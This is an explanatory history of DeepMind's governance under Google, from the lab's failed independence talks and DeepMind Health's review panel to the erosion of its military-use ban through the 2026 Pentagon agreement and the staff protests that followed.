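The exclusive licence mattered more than DeepMind's legal form. The owner of a technology who grants an exclusive licence normally can't license it to anyone else for the same uses, or use it that way itself. So even with an impeccable charter, DeepMind could still have handed Google everything it made. To protect the safety mission, the licence would have had to list forbidden uses, let DeepMind inspect how Google used the technology, and end if Google broke the terms.

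Suleyman wanted the rules to bind Google legally, but Olson reports that when employees asked how this would work, neither he nor the other leaders could explain it. Nobody had a clear answer on whether DeepMind could sue if Google later put the lab's AI to military use. The leaders asked staff to help write guidelines forbidding the use of DeepMind's AI for human rights abuses or for "bad purposes" generally, but nobody could say exactly what a bad purpose was.

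A better answer to the staff's question about suing would have been that a separate company can enforce a licence against Google in court, much more freely than a subsidiary whose directors Google appoints. This was the strongest legal argument for the plan. But a court can only enforce a written clause, and only if it can tell whether Google has broken it. "No targeting software for weapons" would have been specific enough for a judge to apply. DeepMind would also have had to be willing to sue the company that paid most of its bills.

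Olson thinks part of the trouble was that DeepMind had too few people working on such questions. It planned an ethics team of 25 but reached only about 15, which a former manager blamed on the leadership being too absorbed in separating from Google. By 2020, fewer than a dozen of DeepMind's nearly 1,000 employees worked on ethics. The founders' concern may still have been sincere. They may have thought that control had to come first, since an ethics team inside Google could only advise. But a lab that wanted the world to trust it with AGI could have assigned a few more people to work out the rules.

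After the Aviemore meeting, Google returned the draft agreement marked up with its changes, as is normal in a negotiation. But the founders had already told all of DeepMind that the deal would close within months, so the deadline put pressure on them rather than on Google. September passed without a deal. Olson writes that the leaders kept telling staff the separation was six months away, and that the engineers began to doubt it would ever happen.

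DeepMind's employees weren't supposed to discuss the plan, even with each other. They sometimes used the code name "watermelon" or wrote to each other on the encrypted messaging app Signal, and some managers advised them to keep the subject off Gmail, which Google runs. The secrecy is slightly odd, since Google's management knew about the plan and had proposed part of it. Perhaps the founders wanted to keep their fallback options private. But the secrecy also hurt them, because public attention was one of the few things that might have hurried Google along, and hardly anyone outside the two companies knew about the plan.

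In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Any plan to move DeepMind's applied teams into Google needed senior people there to take them in and agree on the boundary between their work and DeepMind's. His departure meant Google had to reorganize the leadership of its own AI work, so it was a bad time to settle that boundary permanently.

### Fifteen billion dollars over ten years

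Later proposals addressed funding more directly. Mallaby reports that a 2018 term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years, three times the amount pledged for the walk-out. This addressed a weakness in the 2016 plan, under which Alphabet could have given DeepMind its own board and then denied it adequate funding.

The sum averages $1.5 billion a year. DeepMind's loss for 2019 was £477 million, or about $660 million, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), so the offer would have looked generous in 2018. It would have looked less generous by the early 2020s, when DeepMind was using an average of more than $1.9 billion of Google's capital a year. A research company on this budget would have had to ask Google for more money well before the ten years were up, and Google could then have asked for something in return.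 The founders could have reduced the problem with a clause tying the funding to the cost of computing power, if they had foreseen how fast that cost would grow and Google had been willing to sign an open-ended commitment.

The proposal would have committed Google for ten years to a company it no longer controlled, in return for a limited licence. Alphabet's leaders still had to agree to the deal, and they never completed it. A term sheet doesn't usually oblige anyone to do so.

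In December 2019 Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Pichai, the executive with the most reason to keep DeepMind, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Page and Brin kept their votes, so they could in theory still have intervened. At about the same time, Suleyman, who had led much of the campaign for independence with Hassabis, left DeepMind for a job at Google. The talks continued for more than a year, but DeepMind's founders seem to have had nothing left to bargain with that they hadn't already tried.

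### Google's case for keeping control

Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab, The Verge reported, drawing on Olson's article in the Wall Street Journal. This is a weak argument about who should control AGI, because the amount Google had spent doesn't show whether it would use the technology well. It is a much better argument about ownership. Google had bought the company at a price its shareholders accepted, and Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%. The founders now wanted much of the control back without offering to return the money.

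Google also depended on what DeepMind made. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* lists WaveNet, a system that generates speech, and features for Android phones among DeepMind's contributions. Some of the benefits were hard to measure at the time, and Hodson quotes a Google employee who thought DeepMind's claims about saving energy in data centres were partly public relations. But according to Dastin, DeepMind took in more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet. Internal prices aren't market prices, so the figure may not show what the work was worth, but it suggests Pichai was right to think Google would need the lab.

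Google had good reasons to refuse DeepMind independence even if it cared about safety. An independent DeepMind could have raised its prices, turned to problems of no use to Google, or failed, leaving Google without a supplier. An exclusive licence would have reduced some of these risks, but a stricter licence would have made the lab less independent. Pichai has reasonably described DeepMind as a long-term investment, since few owners would have carried losses like these for so long. According to Axios, Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue.

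It is also not obvious that the founders would have been safer guardians. The Verge, citing people familiar with the plans, reports that the founders argued no single corporate entity should control AI this powerful. But a spin-out would have moved control towards a smaller organisation with the same founders in charge. Some people who know Hassabis told Dastin that he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. According to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive suggested to him over dinner in about 2019 that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should then work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined. He may have had good reasons to distrust OpenAI, and an informal pact isn't much of a safeguard. But he turned down a way to share control of AGI, even though shared control was the principle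 behind the argument with Google.

Google's case against a spin-out doesn't address the condition it accepted when it bought DeepMind, that an independent board would oversee AGI. Google could have kept every share in DeepMind and still appointed the board's members, convened it and given it the right to see the research. Refusing a spin-out was defensible, but Google still owed the founders the oversight it had agreed to.

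### How the talks ended

DeepMind's leaders told staff in late April 2021 that the negotiations were over, as Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal the following month. Singh (2021) summarises the article in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* and says that Alphabet called off the talks. DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, so they had changed little since 2017.

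Reports differ on how long the negotiations took. Analytics India Magazine gives two years, while Axios, following Mallaby, gives three years for the lawyers' and bankers' work. Both figures are shorter than the time between the 2015 reorganisation and the 2021 announcement. The talks probably alternated between busy periods and long quiet ones, with each source counting a different stretch.

Commenting on the outcome, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy is valuable, and Hodson had found in 2019 that Google hadn't interfered much with the lab's research, but a parent company that lets a lab run itself can later change its mind. Google had already done so with DeepMind's health work, which it took over in 2018, closing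 the outside panel that reviewed it. In health, Google had therefore gained the applied work it would have received under Pichai's split, without giving up the research.

Olson also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Its members were senior enough to stop a project and discussed existing systems, so it may have been more useful from day to day than the board that met at SpaceX. But the 2016 term sheet had offered three independent directors, three from DeepMind and three from Alphabet. Under the new arrangement, DeepMind researchers who objected to Google's plans for their technology would take their objections to Google's own executives. The Wall Street Journal's article reportedly didn't mention what had become of the original ethics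 board.

In November 2021, about six months after the talks ended, Alphabet turned some of DeepMind's work into a separate company. Fortune reported the launch of Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, with Hassabis as chief executive. Alphabet remained its parent company. Isomorphic could sell to pharmaceutical companies, so it didn't depend on a single customer as DeepMind did. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. He continues to lead Isomorphic.

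## DeepMind Health and its outside review panel, 2016 to 2019

Google's takeover of DeepMind's health work is much easier to examine than the two companies' secret talks about independence. DeepMind's health customers were public hospitals, so regulators, journalists and eventually a court investigated its agreements with them. DeepMind made its promises about patient records two years after Google bought it, when the founders could no longer refuse to sell. The promises came from DeepMind rather than Google, although they were largely about what Google would do.

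DeepMind set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 under Suleyman. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff about acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few symptoms at first. Doctors usually detect it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, but a result could sit unread on an office computer for hours. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already had a standard formula for spotting worrying results, and Streams sent the resulting alerts to doctors' and nurses' phones. The app used no AI, though DeepMind hoped to add some later.

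### The Royal Free's records

DeepMind built Streams with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs several hospitals. According to the Court of Appeal in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the trust signed an information-sharing agreement with Google on 29 September 2015 and in October transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, covering five years. A live feed continued for almost two years after that. None of the patients knew about the transfer at the time, and nobody asked for their consent. The agreement also let Google and DeepMind use the records for more than direct patient care, including to improve their commercial prospects.

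Google told the court that testing the app involved the records of only 200 to 300 patients. The claimants' lawyer argued that it involved all 1.6 million, and the judges didn't need to settle the point. If Google was right, the trust had handed over more than 5,000 records for each one used in testing. A working alert system needs the medical history of anyone who might arrive at the hospital, but doctors did not start using Streams on the wards until February 2017.

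In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients about the test. The ICO did not fine the trust but asked it to sign an undertaking to change its practices. The ruling was against the trust because it was the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. DeepMind was a "data processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had underestimated the rules around patient data and paid too little attention to patients.

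The legal argument continued after the ruling. The law firm Linklaters audited Streams for the trust and concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing could count as part of direct care. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health information, disagreed.

### Suleyman's promise and the panel

New Scientist reported on the data arrangement in April 2016, and criticism followed. That July, Suleyman wrote that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google. He also promised that patients' records would never be "linked or associated" with Google accounts, products or services, as ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* recounts.

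The promise had no exceptions and no end date. It was a strange one to make that summer, because the Royal Free's contract was then with Google UK, and the trust didn't replace it with a DeepMind contract until November. Suleyman could speak for the division he ran but could not bind the company that owned it, and a patient who relied on his words had no contract with either.

The other safeguard was an Independent Review Panel of nine outsiders. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. The other members included Richard Horton, who edited the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had led the British government's digital service. In its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms:

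- Members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked.
- They chose what to investigate, and saw DeepMind's contracts with the Royal Free without redactions.
- They could hire any outside expert without DeepMind's approval.
- DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year and covered the excess when they spent £59,315.

In return, the panel only had to publish an annual report. Suleyman wrote that he wanted critical people who would "yell at us", and admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing to go without non-disclosure agreements. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

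But the panel had no power over decisions. It could not stop a project or delay a contract, and nothing in its published terms prevented DeepMind from closing it. Suleyman had also picked every member, which the members thought was too informal. They worried, too, that unpaid work would exclude people whose employers wouldn't donate their time. In 2018 they agreed with DeepMind that each member would receive £6,157 a year and that DeepMind's head of applied AI, Suleyman's own job, would have the final say on appointments. Members would also give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Each change was reasonable, but together they made the panel slightly less independent of the company.

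### What the panel reported

The panel's first report appeared within days of the ICO's ruling. Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, whom the panel had commissioned for a legal opinion, concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts. The panel therefore left the legality of the transfer to the regulator, since reviewing the hospital was not its job. This was correct, but it meant the most serious complaint about Streams fell mostly outside the panel's remit.

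The panel was more useful on matters within DeepMind's control. It hired security specialists, who found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity, and DeepMind later dealt with them. Kidney, eye and cancer specialists reviewed the medical projects. The panel may have understood the technology less well. Quartz reported that members did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, even after having special access to its staff and systems.

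The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), examined the promise on DeepMind's website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. The panel asked whether people could rely on this, and pointed out that DeepMind's breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. It thought the cloud was secure and saw no plan to use the data for advertising, but complained that nobody had explained what "connected" meant.

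The panel then asked whether Alphabet could instruct DeepMind Health to break its promises, and how much a new chief executive could change. It accepted that the law and the hospital contracts would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law required, and the panel could see nothing that would preserve them. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and the rest of DeepMind, and to specify what data could pass to other Alphabet companies.

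This was good advice, but DeepMind Health probably could not follow it alone. As part of DeepMind, it needed its owner's agreement to entrench anything, and DeepMind's founders had by then spent about three years failing to get a similar agreement for the whole lab. Dominic King, a former surgeon who led the health team, wrote in the company's public reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), that the panel's robust challenges "make us better".

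### Google takes over the health team

Google announced its own health division, Google Health, on 8 November 2018, five months after the panel's warning. On 13 November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind's partner hospitals had received three days' notice, according to documents Hodson cites from freedom of information requests. DeepMind wouldn't tell him when the discussions had begun, but said it had told the public soon after the hospitals for the sake of transparency.

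In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented Streams' move to Google as a major milestone. They hoped Google, with its experience of building products for billions of people, would turn Streams into an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere. The team would stay in London under King.

The panel closed. It had reviewed DeepMind Health under an agreement with that company, and Google had no obligation to keep the panel going. Earlier that year the panel had written twelve principles, on subjects such as privacy and reasonable profit, and planned to judge the company against them every year, but DeepMind Health completed the exercise only once.

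Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University, called the announcement "trust demolition". Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'* reported King's reply that contracts and data had not moved to Google "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent. DeepMind also told Hodson that Google could not use Streams patient data to provide other products, even if Streams became a Google service.

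That narrower assurance probably covered what most patients feared, that Google would add their medical history to what it already knew about them. But Suleyman had promised more. Once Streams belonged to Google, its records were associated with a Google product, so on the ordinary meaning of his words the promise was broken.

### The contracts, the data and the app

DeepMind did keep the promise about consent. The transfer took another ten months while the hospitals considered it. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five trusts, including the Royal Free, signed their agreements over to Google in September 2019. Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health* reported that a sixth, Yeovil District Hospital, declined, citing a lack of need rather than privacy concerns.

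This promise had better legal support than Suleyman's. Under English law, a company can't normally pass its duties under a contract to someone else unless the other party agrees. Google therefore needed each hospital's signature, and Yeovil could refuse. Neither the patients nor the panel had a comparable right.

The hospitals were imperfect guardians, though. The Royal Free was deciding whether Google could take over its patients' data two years after the regulator found it had failed to inform those patients properly. A trust whose staff liked the app also had practical reasons to sign, since the team that maintained it was moving to Google anyway.

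On paper, the hospitals kept control of the records. DeepMind stated in September 2019 that its partners had full control of all patient data, and that the team would use it only to improve care, under their instructions. There is no public evidence that Google linked the records to people's accounts or used them for advertising. The 2015 arrangement had ended before the takeover. Its live feed stopped in September 2017, when DeepMind was due to return the identifiable data and destroy its copies.

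Streams did not last long at Google. The Royal Free stopped using it to detect acute kidney injury in about November 2019, two months after signing the new agreement, though it kept the app for other purposes until January 2023. In August 2021 Google confirmed that it was shutting Streams down. Nearly all the trusts had stopped using it by then, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. Patients lost a safeguard when Streams moved to Google, and the worldwide expansion that had been the main argument for the move never happened.

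Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The claim concerned the original transfer and use of the records, not the 2018 takeover or Suleyman's promise. A High Court judge dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

Prismall had brought a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest. Both sides accepted that every member of the group therefore needed a realistic chance of winning. Some records showed little more than a brief hospital visit, which the patient might have talked about publicly, and the judges did not think such a patient had a viable claim. They stressed that individual patients with stronger cases might still have succeeded if they had sued in time. But few people will pay for a lawsuit against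 Google over one hospital record, so the companies had little reason to worry about claims that each patient had to bring separately.

### The argument about outside overseers

Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis's biographer Mallaby argue that members of outside panels serve their own reputations, so a member who wants to look independent has a reason to criticise the company in public, whether or not the criticism is deserved. On this view, a company that invites outsiders in takes on a risk and gets little useful oversight.

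The DeepMind panel doesn't seem to have been seeking attention, since its reports often praise DeepMind and many of their criticisms are small and practical. For example, the panel noticed that clinicians couldn't operate the app in surgical gloves, and it objected that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in shop vouchers instead of cash, which was hardest on the poorest of them. Its most embarrassing criticism, that Alphabet might override DeepMind's promises, turned out to be right.

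Reputation can also make an overseer too gentle, because people don't like to admit they lent their name to something ineffective. Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left over concerns that the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. The panel's report six months later names him only as one of three members to be replaced by new appointees, and doesn't mention that he had resigned or why. The omission may have had an innocent reason, such as a wish for privacy, but readers trying to judge the panel would have wanted to know.

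Bracken had asked Suleyman to give panel members the powers and accountability of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without managing it. Hodson's sources say Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Huppert answered that the panel was "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and owed no duty of confidentiality.

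Huppert had a point, because a director who disagreed with DeepMind's handling of Google would ordinarily have had to say so in private, while the panel published its doubts where journalists and hospital managers could read them. But publicity works best before a decision, and it needs somebody who can act on it. The panel had access to DeepMind Health, and the decision that ended this access also involved Google. The public heard about that decision only after the companies had made it.

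Bracken's diagnosis therefore looks correct, at least on the most important question. His remedy would have helped less than it seems. Non-executive directors could have demanded papers and voted against the transfer, but Google could have removed them at will unless their seats were protected. The hospitals' contracts gave them something close to a veto, which was more useful to them than a board seat would have been.

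Google's own attempt to get outside advice went worse. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

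The council collapsed over who belonged on it before anyone could judge its advice, though Brin and Mallaby could reasonably cite it as a case where the members' reputations overwhelmed the work. DeepMind's panel had a narrower job and members who mostly knew about hospitals or technology, and it produced two detailed reports. The council had even less authority than the panel, since it could only advise, and Google's own employees were the ones who forced the company to act in those nine days.

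## DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and the promised ban on military use

The ban on military use was the simplest protection that DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014. Google only had to turn down certain work, so the ban didn't depend on a board or panel, and it applied immediately rather than only once AGI was developed. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner is a research scientist who left the lab over its military work, so his article is hardly neutral, but the quotation comes from a founder who negotiated the term. Read literally, the wording goes well beyond weapons and would stop an army from using DeepMind's software even to plan truck repairs.

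While DeepMind was a separate lab with its own code, it was fairly clear what it had produced. Google's reorganisation of its AI research in 2023 made this much less clear.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became a sensation within days of its release in November 2022. Google had done some of the most important research behind it but had no comparable product on the market. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis reacted by saying, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard."

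On 20 April 2023 Google announced it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist. The merger put Hassabis in charge of most of Google's work on advanced AI, two years after he had argued unsuccessfully for taking DeepMind out of Google.

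The lab's duties also changed. DeepMind had mostly chosen its own research problems, and other parts of Google had used the results where they could. Google DeepMind's main job was to build Gemini, the family of general-purpose models that Google launched in December 2023 and added to its search engine, phones and office software. In October 2024, Google moved the Gemini app team into the lab.

Google DeepMind became slower to publish. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to build a competitor. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. This was an understandable response to competition, but it left outsiders knowing less about what the lab's technology could do and who might want it.

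DeepMind gained a great deal from the merger. It no longer had to share Google's computing power with a second frontier project. Google also depended on Hassabis's lab for its most important product, which gave him more influence over the company than he had as head of a distant research subsidiary. But DeepMind lost most of its remaining separation from Google. One employee told TIME in April 2024 that DeepMind might have been unhappy about defence contracts in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

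### Why the ban became hard to apply

The ban depends on where a technology came from, and Gemini came from both labs. Google developed the transformer, DeepMind contributed years of research on training large models, and the people who build Gemini now work in one organisation. Google could not sensibly separate out DeepMind's contribution and sell the rest to a military.

Google could argue that the parties in 2014 had in mind the work of a lab with about 50 employees, and never meant to stop Google from selling its main product to an entire class of customers. On this reading, the ban now covers only some old software that few people would want to buy. The founders could answer that Gemini clearly comes out of DeepMind, since an organisation called Google DeepMind makes it, and that Google merged the labs knowing what it had signed. On their reading, the merger extended the ban to nearly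 all of Google's most advanced AI.

The founders' reading fits the reported words better. Google's reading may be closer to what both sides expected at the time, which a judge would also consider. The contract may contain a definition that settles the question, but its text isn't public. A ban on selling to armed forces, whichever lab had made the product, would clearly have survived the merger, but Google would have been much less likely to agree to it.

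If Google made the promise only to DeepMind, the ban is also hard to enforce, like any contract between a parent and its subsidiary, because the parent controls the company that would have to sue. No founder appears to have gone to court over the ban.

### Google's own rule, 2018

Google adopted a second restriction on military work because its employees protested. In 2018 it was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

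That June, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. Google ruled out AI for weapons and for other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights. The list also included technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google could proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

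The principles applied to all of Google, not just to DeepMind's technology, but unlike the 2014 ban, they allowed Google to work for armed forces. They were also legally weaker, because Google could rewrite them whenever it wanted and had promised nothing to anyone who could sue. According to TIME, the principles soon replaced the ethics board, which had met once, at SpaceX. The founders had asked for a group of people who could judge Google's conduct, but Google interpreted the principles itself.

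In the same year, DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. Hassabis, Legg and Dean also signed it as individuals.

In December 2022, Google nevertheless won a share of a $9 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the US military, according to The Next Web. Once DeepMind's technology became part of Google's cloud products, cloud customers could buy it.

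### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 about Google's contracts with military organisations. TIME had reported a month earlier that Google supplied the Israeli Ministry of Defense directly under Project Nimbus, a larger cloud contract with the Israeli government. The signatories thought any involvement with military and weapons manufacturing damaged the lab's standing in responsible AI and contradicted Google's AI Principles. They said they weren't taking a position on any particular conflict.

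They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and arms makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Three months later, four people with knowledge of the matter said that Google had done none of these things.

Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. Her answer was probably accurate about DeepMind's own work, but the staff were asking what Google's customers did. Other Google workers said that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud, so it might not be able to tell when a customer broke the policy.

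Google's spokesperson said that Nimbus covered ordinary commercial cloud work by Israeli ministries and wasn't directed at sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory called this "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant. The defence was still narrower than the one Google would use two years later, because it implied that it wouldn't have covered classified military work.

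### The change of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of its AI Principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web notes, and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and committed to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

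Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner says this can't be true, because Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google's values were the same and that it still weighed benefits against risks, as it had since 2018. That reading has some merit, but the 2018 text prohibited weapons with no exception for cases where the benefits looked large. After February 2025, Google would decide each case as it arose instead of ruling weapons out in advance, which is a major change for a company under pressure from a powerful customer.

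Hassabis had a reason to doubt voluntary limits. At an AI summit in Paris the week after the announcement, he told Axios (2025) that rules on AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. A company that refuses military work by itself may lose the work to a competitor. The founders could have made the same objection in 2014, but they asked for the ban anyway.

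### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Google's work for the US military then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Gemini. In March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the department's three million staff to use on unclassified systems. The next step was to extend their use to classified networks.

Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday, 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing Pentagon contract. The technology publication The Information first reported the wording, which Reuters could not verify. In the reported text:

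- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google's system "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either.
- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

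Lawyers usually write "shall not" when they want to forbid something. Experts told Nolan that the "should not" wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it appears. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which may amount to mass surveillance. No American law bans autonomous weapons as such.

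A company without a legal right to stop a use might still train its model to refuse it, but the duty to adjust filters weakens this remaining safeguard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks lawful government use.

OpenAI had accepted similar terms, but it says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock was more cautious because OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and other clauses may undermine the contract's guarantees.

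Google still refused some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So internal review could stop a project, at least when its purpose was obvious from the start. Reviewers had much less to judge in the classified agreement, because the Pentagon did not have to say what it would use Gemini for.

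### Google's defence

Google publicly defended its Pentagon deal by saying it belonged to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that Google applied its expertise to areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and vehicle fleet maintenance. Google also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo after the signing, management told employees that Google "proudly" works with the military.

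A reasonable argument for the no-veto clause is that most people wouldn't want a software supplier to overrule an elected government's lawful decisions in a war, and the supplier would often know less than the officials it was overruling. Refusing also carried a business risk. When Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

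But Google's statement about oversight is considerably weaker than its 2018 principles. The word "domestic" leaves out surveillance of people in other countries, which the principles had covered. The 2026 statement also allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, although the 2018 principles ruled out Google's help with weapons altogether. Even Google's relatively harmless examples are hard to reconcile with the ban as Hassabis described it, because maintaining an army's vehicles is still a military purpose.

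| Earlier undertaking | Would it have ruled out the 2026 agreement? |
|---|---|
| Ban in the 2014 sale | Yes, if Gemini counts as technology from DeepMind |
| AI Principles, 2018 | Partly. Google could have supplied Gemini for logistics, but would have had to exclude weapons and some surveillance |
| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | Only if supplying a model that the buyer may put into such weapons counts as supporting them |
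| AI Principles, 2025 | No, as long as Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks |

The 2014 ban, as Hassabis describes it, is therefore the strictest of the four. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the episode, treats the agreement as exactly what Hassabis meant to prevent when he made the ban a condition of selling DeepMind, and calls it "a cautionary tale". That judgement is fair, given what the public knows of the promise. It is harder to say whether Google also broke a contract, because the founders may have released Google from the term at some point, or the sale agreement may have defined DeepMind's technology too narrowly to include Gemini.

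### Letters and resignations

More than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to reject the agreement on the day he got it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. In their letter, they objected to lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses. The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, but Google kept the contract.

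The same method had worked in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also made technology workers less secure. This time, Google could also point to two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, that had already signed. Many employees didn't know about the agreement. Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 at night, and says that Google never announced it internally.

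Before Google signed, Turner tried to change the terms. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to leave, because he thought losing Dean would be a disaster for Google. He assumes Dean didn't make the threat, since he would have expected it to result in at least some binding limits in the contract. That is a guess, as Google might have refused Dean too. Turner left on 9 June 2026. Dean had left by early August, and nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

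Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined the lab in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop work for a time, starting the day after the agreement became public. She also published the lab's employment agreement, which forbids researchers from disparaging DeepMind for the rest of their lives. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to change that clause for existing contracts. The change is important for finding out whether Google keeps its promises, because most of what the public knows about them came from former employees.

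### The union drive

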